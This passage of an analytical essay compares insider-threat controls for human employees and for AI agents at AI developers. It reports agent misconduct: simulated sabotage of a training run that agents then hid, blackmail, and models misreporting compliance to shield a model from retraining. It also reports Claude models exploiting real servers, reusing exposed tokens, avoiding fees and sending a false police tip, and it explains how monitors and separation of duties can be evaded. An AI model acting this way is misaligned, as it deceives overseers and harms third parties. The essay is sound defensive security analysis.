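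Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures. Gemini's output also included suspicions that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs.

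The fictional lead had reacted to the agent's objections by restricting its right to post in a discussion channel. This limited the agent's complaints, but the agent could still change the files of the disputed training run.

### The controls compared

| Control | For an employee | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Vetting** | Checks one person at a time | Tests of one model cover every copy |
| **Need-to-know** | People remember what they learned in earlier jobs | A new session can start with only what the task needs |
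| **Separation of duties** | Two people have to collude | Two copies can fail alike without any contact |
| **Two-person approval** | Both people are accountable | Works only if people keep the right to approve |
| **Activity logs** | Cover part of what a person does | Can cover every message and command |
| **Behavioural alerts** | Compare people with their usual habits | Can compare an agent with its assigned task |
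| **Removing access** | May harm an innocent person | The company can pause the agent and resume it later |

### Vetting and need-to-know

Employers vet people through references, criminal record checks and interviews. The nearest equivalent for an agent is testing its model before internal use. A company can test a model in thousands of invented situations, far more than a job candidate would accept. The results apply to every copy of the model, but any fault the tests miss may also be in every copy.

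Running many agents also makes rare faults common. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 30,000 agents that each complete ten tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. The rate could be higher still if the tests don't resemble the agents' work or if the model recognises that it is being tested.

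Vetting also becomes outdated faster for an agent than for an employee. An employee can be deceived or bribed, but this usually takes time and has to be repeated for each person. An agent that passed every test may, hours later, follow instructions planted in a file, and so may every other agent that reads that file. NIST's catalogue includes extra monitoring of people during a probationary period. A developer could treat a new model similarly by starting it on less sensitive work and widening its access only after reviewing what it did.

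Need-to-know is easier to apply to agents than to people. An engineer who moves from the security team to the product team still remembers the security team's secrets. A company can start a new agent session without those secrets, if it also limits the agent's stored memory. This control addresses the blackmail scenario, because an agent that sorts business email doesn't need an executive's private messages. The agent fixing the slow service also doesn't need to read the code of its monitors.

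### Separation of duties among copies of one model

Separation of duties "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", according to NIST wording reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. If one engineer writes a change and another has to approve it, a dishonest engineer needs to find a dishonest colleague, and may get reported for asking. The approver may also catch honest mistakes, because they have different experience.

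Suppose one agent writes the change and a second agent approves it, each under its own account. The server's check passes because the accounts are different. But if both agents run on the same model, they share the same abilities and tendencies. A gap in the model's knowledge that led the first agent to write a flaw may stop the second from recognising it. If the first agent acted on hidden instructions in a file, the second may read the same file. If the first agent was pursuing a harmful result, the second may pursue it too, and the two don't have to communicate to act consistently.

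The chance that a harmful change gets merged is the chance that the author writes one, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it given that this author wrote it. The reviewer's chance of missing this author's flaws can be much higher than its general error rate. Suppose ten of the 10,000 changes that agents propose in a month contain a serious flaw. A reviewer with different weaknesses that catches 90% of serious flaws would let one through. A copy of the author might also catch 90% of flaws in a general test, but only 20% of these ten, because the same model failed to avoid them when writing the changes. Eight would get through. The 20% is invented, and a company should measure the real figure on flaws that its own agents have written.

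Lynch and colleagues found some evidence that a model's judgement of another model's conduct can depend on whether it approves of that conduct. They showed models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was no, but the prompt added that the developer would use "non-compliant" records to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging refusals by the same model, answered wrongly in 82.2% of its attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 85.6%. When the researchers reversed the consequence but kept the same records, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%.

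Four models from other developers gave the wrong answer between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to find morally important, so these results don't show that the other models are more reliable judges in general. The experiment involved labels rather than code, but it shows that a reviewer can understand the facts and still report something else, which a second account can't prevent.

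Mythos Preview's errors fell to 6.7% when stricter instructions defined compliance precisely, mostly because it declined to give either label. Several Claude models still chose the false label in up to 26.7% of attempts when they were explicitly allowed to decline. A company that uses models as reviewers should therefore give them exact criteria and send every refusal to a person, but it can't assume that a reviewer will always decline instead of giving a false label.

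Model review is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes, since a second copy of a model may notice a bug in a routine change that the first one missed. Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of pull requests among its blocking measures, and by August 2026 it also used automated review for infrastructure code before merging. But a second copy shouldn't count as the independent party that separation of duties requires.

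A different model from the one that wrote the code is a better reviewer because an older version, or a model from another developer, may have different faults. The heterogeneity control in SP 800-53 uses varied technologies for a similar reason, so that one flaw doesn't disable all of them. But models learn from much of the same public text, so they may still share some faults. A developer also may not want to send its most secret code to a competitor. Fixed tests that the author can't edit provide a more independent check where the requirement is precise. A person should approve the most sensitive changes.

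Agents can also make it easier for a human insider to act alone. In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues had a founder ask an agent to help hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. A dishonest employee who once needed a colleague's help could ask an agent instead, with less fear of being reported. So the company has to stop the agent from using any permission the employee doesn't have.

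### Two-person approval

NIST's dual authorisation control requires two authorised people to approve an action before it happens, and NIST suggests rotating them to make collusion harder. For agents, the main danger is delegation. Suppose Alice's agent asks for access to model weights and Bob's agent approves the request with Bob's delegated rights. The records show two employees, but possibly neither looked at the request, and the same model may have both made and approved it.

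People should therefore never delegate the right to approve requests to their agents. One way to enforce this is to require a hardware security key that someone has to touch for each approval. The touch proves that a person was present, but not that they understood the request.

People can't approve everything agents do, but they can handle a small number of sensitive requests. If two approvers each spend five minutes on every request for access to model weights, 40 requests a day take less than seven hours of work in total.

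### Logs, alerts and response times

A developer can record everything an agent reads, writes and runs, whereas an employer can't record everything employees say to each other. Logs that link each action to an agent and a person are useful only if the agent can't change them. NIST's control on separation of duties requires that staff who administer access don't also administer audits. By the same reasoning, an agent that manages permissions shouldn't manage the logs.

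Complete logs are too long for people to read, so models do most of the first review. In February 2026, Anthropic had a supervisor model check at least 10% of code edits and shell commands in Claude Code for more than 90% of its employees. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. The security team separately monitored servers and employees' devices, with tools designed mainly to detect outside attackers and malicious staff.

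The supervisor ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and monitored the main model, Opus 4.6. Using a different version gives some independence, but probably less than using a model with a different training history. Outside tests have also found gaps in developers' monitoring of their agents.

Alerts designed for people often look for a change in habits, such as an accountant downloading source code at 3 a.m. An agent may normally switch from billing to a training cluster within an hour, at any time of day, so it is better to compare its actions with its assigned task. If an agent assigned to fix a slow service opens the storage for model weights, that should trigger an alert even if the agent has permission. A company can also compare many agents on similar tasks and look for any that behave differently, but this fails if they all misbehave in the same way.

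OpenAI has published the clearest time limits for responding to alerts, with 30 minutes to send an alert and 30 more to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams.

This rule makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. That clearly improves on OpenAI's response in June 2026, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert about network scanning. Paging three teams also means the researchers who want the results aren't the only people deciding whether to stop.

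However, the time limits suit people better than agents. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 360 in an hour, and 700 such agents can take 252,000. The first half-hour also starts only when monitoring identifies a problem, so the rule doesn't limit how long misconduct can continue undetected.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Less than 1% of the exposure came after Anthropic learned of it.

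Automatic pauses are faster. OpenAI has also built a monitor that follows a long agent session, pauses it when the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, and alerts the user. If it was a false alarm, the user can let the session continue. Pausing one session causes so little disruption that a company can accept many false alarms. Stopping a large training run is far more disruptive, which is a reason to have people make that decision, but with a short deadline.

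### Removing access and the lack of deterrence

Employers often remove a person's access before announcing a dismissal, because CERT's research found that many thefts of company secrets happen around the time an employee leaves. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned from email that it would be replaced, and could still send messages. A company that no longer trusts an agent should likewise revoke its access first and discuss the reasons where the agent can't read them.

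A company can suspend an agent on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend an employee. Suspending an innocent employee can damage their career, but the company can pause an agent, check its work and resume it from a saved state an hour later. It can also stop every copy of a model at once, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, but this stops all the useful work too. A company that depends on one model for most of its code will be reluctant to stop it, so it should keep another model ready to take over urgent work.

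People also behave well partly because they fear losing their jobs or going to prison, but an agent has no career or freedom to lose. Threatening to replace it could make things worse, since that threat was one of the conditions that led to blackmail in the 2025 study. Developers can train a model out of bad behaviour, but if they penalise only what a monitor catches, they may teach it to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified a classifier for its training environments to avoid creating this incentive. Controls on agents therefore have to prevent harm, because punishment afterwards won't discourage the next attempt.

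### Model weights

*Activating ASL-3 protections* reports that Anthropic had more than 100 security controls in place in May 2025, when it introduced a stronger standard of protection for model weights, called ASL-3. The company's February 2026 Risk Report describes ten of these controls, which differ in how much they help against an agent already inside the company.

Limits on outgoing bandwidth work equally well against people and agents. A model's weights can fill several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Separate network zones, rules on where staff can store weights, and central monitoring also apply to both people and agents.

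Two-party approval works if both parties are people. Anthropic's February report attaches a redacted note to this control, so the public account of it is incomplete. Hardware keys and hourly re-authentication help only if a person has to take part each time.

Three controls are better suited to stopping outsiders than internal agents. Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices, lets only approved devices log in to systems that hold weights, and permits sensitive operations only from approved network locations. These rules make stolen credentials much less useful to a thief elsewhere. But an internal agent may be approved software running on an approved device in an approved location, so it can meet all three conditions without doing anything unusual.

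Anthropic's standard covers most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", and a policy change in May 2025 extended that exclusion to its commitments. The February report defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. If the definition applied to agents, an agent with standing access to a training cluster would count as a sophisticated insider, however simple its work. Anthropic has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, which is the right response to this gap.

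One critic doubts that Anthropic meets even its narrower commitment. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the commitment covers corporate espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their clouds, so some of their staff, and possibly their agents, may also count as insiders. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and believes no other leading developer can either.

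RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs with about $1,000, and level 2 should stop a professional working for several weeks with $10,000. Level 3 should withstand criminal groups and insiders, or roughly ten experts with $1 million. Level 4 should withstand standard operations by leading state agencies, with about $10 million, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations, with up to $1 billion. RAND's level 3 is a separate standard from Anthropic's ASL-3.

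Agents don't fit neatly into RAND's levels, which measure attackers by their people, time and money. Hundreds of agents can work on one problem for a small fraction of what hundreds of experts would cost. Agents may also combine an insider's access with technical skills that Anthropic associates with states, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws. A company that plans only for level 3 because RAND places insiders there could seriously underestimate its own agents.

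The EU's Code of Practice addresses models as insiders more directly, because it counts self-copying and sabotage by models among insider threats. Its measures include background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, training staff to recognise and report insider threats, sandboxes around models, and checks for tampering with training data. The first two apply to employees, the sandboxes apply to agents, and the data checks help against both. These measures leave a weakness, because the Code doesn't ask companies to keep copies of one model from approving each other's work.

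### Training pipelines and safeguard code

Duties in a training pipeline need to be separated at several points, because anyone who controls the data, the reward code or the final settings can change what the next model learns. One agent could prepare the data and another could start the run, but a person should approve the combination. The cluster can then check the inputs against a fingerprint of the approved version and block the run if they differ. Neither agent should be able to change the fingerprint. This check would have stopped the simulated Gemini sabotage without anyone judging the agent's motives.

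The code for monitors, permission systems and evaluations should have the same protection, since a harmful change there can hide other harm. A person outside the team that wrote a change should approve it, and agents shouldn't be able to edit the monitors that watch them. They can still suggest improvements, and they may be the best at finding the monitors' bugs. The distinction between proposing and approving changes matters in practice because Anthropic already uses its models to work on safeguards.

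Requiring human review of agents' changes to protected code would slow some safety work, but the workload is manageable if companies define that code narrowly. If agents propose 2,000 changes to it a week and each needs 15 minutes of careful review, the company needs about 13 full-time reviewers. Models can help by sorting the proposals and explaining their effects, as long as the reviewers read the changes themselves and have enough time to reject them.

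## Finding and removing ad hoc access

A developer can apply these controls only to access it knows its agents have. Ad hoc access often escapes them, and it rarely looks suspicious at first. It usually begins when an engineer has to finish something and the quickest way is to reuse a login, copy a key or open a connection.

### How ad hoc access arises

An agent that runs under an engineer's account inherits the engineer's rights, including any left over from earlier projects. A reviewer can detect this use of an account when its records show more activity than one person could produce, such as commands run on two systems in the same second, or constant activity all night while the engineer is on holiday. An ordinary script can leave the same pattern, so the reviewer should compare the times with the agent's session records.

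A team that needs an agent running quickly may give it the service account that already runs the nightly build. Reviewers can detect this by looking for changes in what the account does or where it connects from. If a build account has accessed only code for two years and then starts querying the data warehouse from a new machine, a second program is probably using it.

Teams usually have a good reason for granting an agent extra access to meet a deadline. For example, a team might let an agent write to a dataset the weekend before a training run, then move on to other work once the run starts without removing the permission. A reviewer can find such cases by searching for permissions that the agent hasn't used in months, or that have no expiry date even though the original request is closed.

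Test environments often get loose access because staff assume that nothing in them matters. The signs are outgoing connections from a machine that the company lists as isolated, and working production credentials in a test machine's files. A machine that runs dangerous code shouldn't hold credentials that work anywhere else. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the systems that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's evaluations belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to scan them for malware. Claude's code took credentials from that system and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

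The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, though it no longer is. A search for unapproved connections would have found nothing wrong, so reviewers also have to check whether approved access is still a good idea.

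When a contractor configures an environment, the developer may never check the settings. A reviewer should look for logs that contradict the written description of the environment, and for administrator accounts whose owners aren't in the staff directory. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth break-in, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The test that led to it was built by the same partner whose misconfigured tests led to Anthropic's other three break-ins. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found them in August, at least six months after the break-in, while collecting records to share with METR.

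Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This method works well for finding forgotten access because it looks for evidence of a connection, regardless of what anyone believed about the settings. But it finds access only after an agent has used it.

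### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an outage that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper cited four unnamed sources and put the interruption at 13 hours. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts that engineers had let the tool fix a problem without intervening, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment".

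The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that, according to employees, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) had the wrong settings, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted the company about it.

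The two accounts also differ on whether there was a second outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the Financial Times described at least two, and that engineers had been using Kiro and another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper quotes the company as saying that a second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong internally without disrupting customers.

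Amazon told the Financial Times that its agent Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro was working through the engineer's role, so it inherited the excess permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a fault. It also matters that nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which protects against mistakes by both people and agents.

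Amazon doesn't identify the model Kiro was running in its reply. A different model might have chosen a less drastic repair, but it would have had the same permissions. Amazon evidently had some expectation of what the engineer's role allowed, and checking it against the role's actual settings could have revealed the fault before the outage.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases from its evaluations and internal use of Claude, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts in four categories. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used URL-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than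 the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip through the page's police form. The tip mentioned seeing someone "matching the description", although the website contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

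A list of the credentials Anthropic had given the model would not have revealed this risk, because anyone can use the police form without a login. An agent with live internet access can do anything the public can do online, and can also reach anything that website owners have left exposed by mistake.

Other cases involved exposed access of this kind. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a university's scientific tool, found a script on the university's server that would return any file. The model used the script to read its source code, found a flaw in the code and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. In another case, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required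 fee.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the database cases better than the false tip, which Anthropic attributes to the model producing example content.

On September 28, Anthropic discovered the false tip its model had sent 72 days earlier. The police learned of it on October 7 and called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also made anyone outside Anthropic less likely to notice the mistake.

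Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a good rule for restoring access because it requires evidence of safety first. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case it described when it tested them, but this is limited evidence that they will block future cases, which may look different.

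The internet ban covers internal evaluations, but some of the cases came from internal use, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. For example, the token from the state agency's dashboard came up during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project. For its internal agents, the company is instead moving to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment". This should also make ad hoc access easier to find, because reviewers will have fewer places to search.

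The ban also makes some tests less realistic, since a model can't practise on live websites. Saved copies could replace many of these sites. On a saved copy of the police page, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have filled in the form without sending anything to the police.

### How to review agents' access

A review begins with an inventory of every agent and its owner. The company should build the inventory from several independent sources, such as the identity provider, the cluster scheduler, cloud accounts and the logs of the service that runs the models. An agent that appears in the model service's logs but not in the identity provider may be using a person's login.

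The inventory shouldn't rely only on labels that an agent's software can change. Charnock and colleagues describe a March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring, in which METR found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from outside Claude Code. That traffic was then much less likely to be monitored. An inventory that counted agents by the same label would have missed the agent too.

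If an agent's owner has left and nobody else accepts responsibility for it within a few days, the company should suspend it. Suspension is an effective way to find a new owner, because someone who needs the agent will probably complain.

Next, the reviewer compares the permissions each agent holds with those it has used. For an invented agent that maintains the slow service, the results for the past 90 days might look like this:

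| Permission | Times used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Read the service's repository** | 1,240 | Renew |
| **Write to the agent's own branch** | 85 | Renew |
| **Query the customer table** | 0 | Revoke |
| **Restart the service** | 1 | Revoke, and grant again on request |
| **Change alert thresholds** | 3 | Revoke, and find out why the agent did this |
| **Write to the storage for model weights** | 0 | Revoke immediately, and look for copies of the token |

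Reviewers can start with how many times an agent has used each permission, but that number doesn't show whether the agent should have it. An agent may need an otherwise unused permission once a year to recover from a failure, and it may frequently use a permission that is inappropriate for its job. If the agent's job is to fix slow starts, its three changes to alert thresholds deserve more attention than its unused access to the customer table.

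The reviewer should start with access to model weights, training clusters, monitoring code and the systems that grant permissions. They should remove an unused permission to create administrator accounts the day they find it, but can leave one that only allows reading old test results until later.

### Expiry dates

Periodic reviews can't keep up if new exceptions arrive faster than reviewers can remove old ones. A hypothetical company that grants 600 exceptions a month will have 7,200 active after a year if none expires or is revoked. With a 30-day limit and no renewals, it will have only about 600 active at any time.

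The number of live exceptions levels off at the number granted per month multiplied by how many months each one lasts. At 600 a month, a 30-day limit would leave about 600 live exceptions, and a 90-day limit about 1,800. If the work behind an exception takes three days on average, even 30 days is longer than most exceptions need, and only about 60 of the 600 would be in use for their original purpose. Without expiry dates, about 60 of 7,200 would be, or less than 1%.

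Renewals can undo most of this improvement. If owners renew a fraction *r* of exceptions each time they expire, the number of live exceptions eventually settles at 600 ÷ (1 − *r*). At a 20% renewal rate, that is 750. At 90%, the company will have about 4,300 after a year and 6,000 in the long run, which is not far from having no time limit. Each renewal should therefore require a new reason and approval from someone other than the owner.

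The workload is manageable when renewals are rare. At five minutes each, reviewing 7,200 old exceptions takes 600 hours. If the company has 750 live exceptions and owners ask to renew 150 of them each month, reviewing those requests takes 12.5 hours a month. Reviewers can also decide more easily while the people involved still remember why the agent needed the access.

Expiry dates will sometimes stop useful work, such as when a permission ends during an overnight job. The company can reduce this by warning owners a few days ahead and letting them extend access once for a short, fixed period. It shouldn't offer automatic extensions for the most sensitive systems, because a forgotten key there is usually a bigger problem than a failed job.

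### Revoking access and checking that it worked

When an agent no longer needs a permission, the company should disable the permission first and delete it later. If something important breaks, staff can restore it quickly without rushing through a new exception. They also have to cancel anything the agent created with the permission, such as tokens for subagents, new accounts or copies of a key. Otherwise the agent may still have access after it loses the permission.

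An agent can keep its access after a reviewer revokes a permission if the system accepts old tokens until they expire or a second role grants the same right. The reviewer should then use the agent's old credential to attempt a harmless request from the environment where the agent runs, and confirm that the system refuses it. The reviewer should also try without any credential, since OpenAI's rebuilt package service still accepted some writes without one.

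The reviewer should repeat the test after the longest-lived token has expired, then watch for further attempts to use the old credential. A failed attempt may come from a forgotten scheduled job, which the company can fix properly, or from an agent looking for another way in, in which case the reviewer needs to check what the agent tried next.

Some exceptions will remain because the work requires them. For each one, the company should record the agent, the permission, the owner, the approver, the reason and the expiry date. Stix and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits and risks of wider permissions against those of reduced human oversight, so the record should also describe any check that the exception lets the agent skip. An exception that lets an agent read one more dataset is usually easier to justify than one that lets it merge code without review.

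The company can also use these records to improve its normal process. If 200 of the month's 600 exceptions give agents read access to the same dataset, the standard permissions are probably too narrow. Adding that access to a standard role, with its own expiry date, would remove a third of the exceptions and leave reviewers more time for unusual ones.

Agents can do much of the routine work, such as compiling the inventory and drafting the list of unused permissions. They shouldn't approve their own exceptions or be the only ones to confirm that their access has ended.

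### How outsiders could check

The public has to rely mainly on companies to find and disclose their own mistakes. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in October but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues, lists records that outside evaluators could use for such verification.

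Evaluators could check permissions by reading the settings that determine which tools and websites each agent may use, and the rules of any policy engine that approves its actions. They could also examine how staff requested, approved and reviewed each increase in an agent's permissions. Access records for internal systems would show which infrastructure and data the agents can actually reach, and testing credentials could show whether agents can get more access than their tasks require.

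Evaluators could test whether an agent can obtain processors that nobody granted it, and examine how the company tracks compute use. METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track it. Comparing approved compute with metered compute would provide useful evidence.

No single record is enough to find ad hoc access. A history of permission increases shows only changes made through the normal process, so it won't include a token that an engineer pasted into a settings file. Evaluators could find such a token by comparing that history with records of what agents have accessed. If an agent has used a database without approval, the company has to explain how the agent got access.

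Interviews can fill some of the remaining gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that staff who build and run safety systems often know about undocumented practices. An engineer may know, for example, which account everyone borrows when the normal process is too slow. But engineers might not admit this if they expect to be punished, so companies should, where possible, treat the workarounds they report as faults in the process.

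A company that knows when evaluators are coming can remove embarrassing permissions the week before. That would still improve security, but it would mislead evaluators about normal practice. Dated permission records would help them notice a sudden burst of revocations. Continuous assessments would make this kind of preparation harder, and Charnock and colleagues recommend them, with public reports at least every quarter. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews and extra ones after important events, such as changes to agents' permissions. Unannounced visits are another option, though they are harder to arrange securely.

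Dario Amodei promised an outside team of evaluators ongoing access at Anthropic, including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support. Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments may not cover every record that a permissions review needs.

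When they wrote the paper, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried to review agents' security controls and permissions. METR's work at Anthropic in March covered monitoring, and the investigation at OpenAI in July and August examined how agents behaved during one incident. A permissions review may be harder to arrange because sandbox settings and network rules would be very useful to an attacker. The evaluators' accounts would also add risk for the company, so those accounts should have narrow permissions, activity logs and access that can be revoked quickly.

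A small first trial could cover one team. Evaluators could compare the team's own list of its agents with the model service's logs. They could then pick 60 permissions at random from those the company believes it has revoked, and test whether any still work. If none do, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the team's revocations have failed. At that rate, a company that ends 7,200 exceptions a year could still have nearly 360 failed revocations. If 300 tests found no working permissions, the upper limit would fall to about 1%, or 72 a year. A program could run most of those tests in an afternoon.
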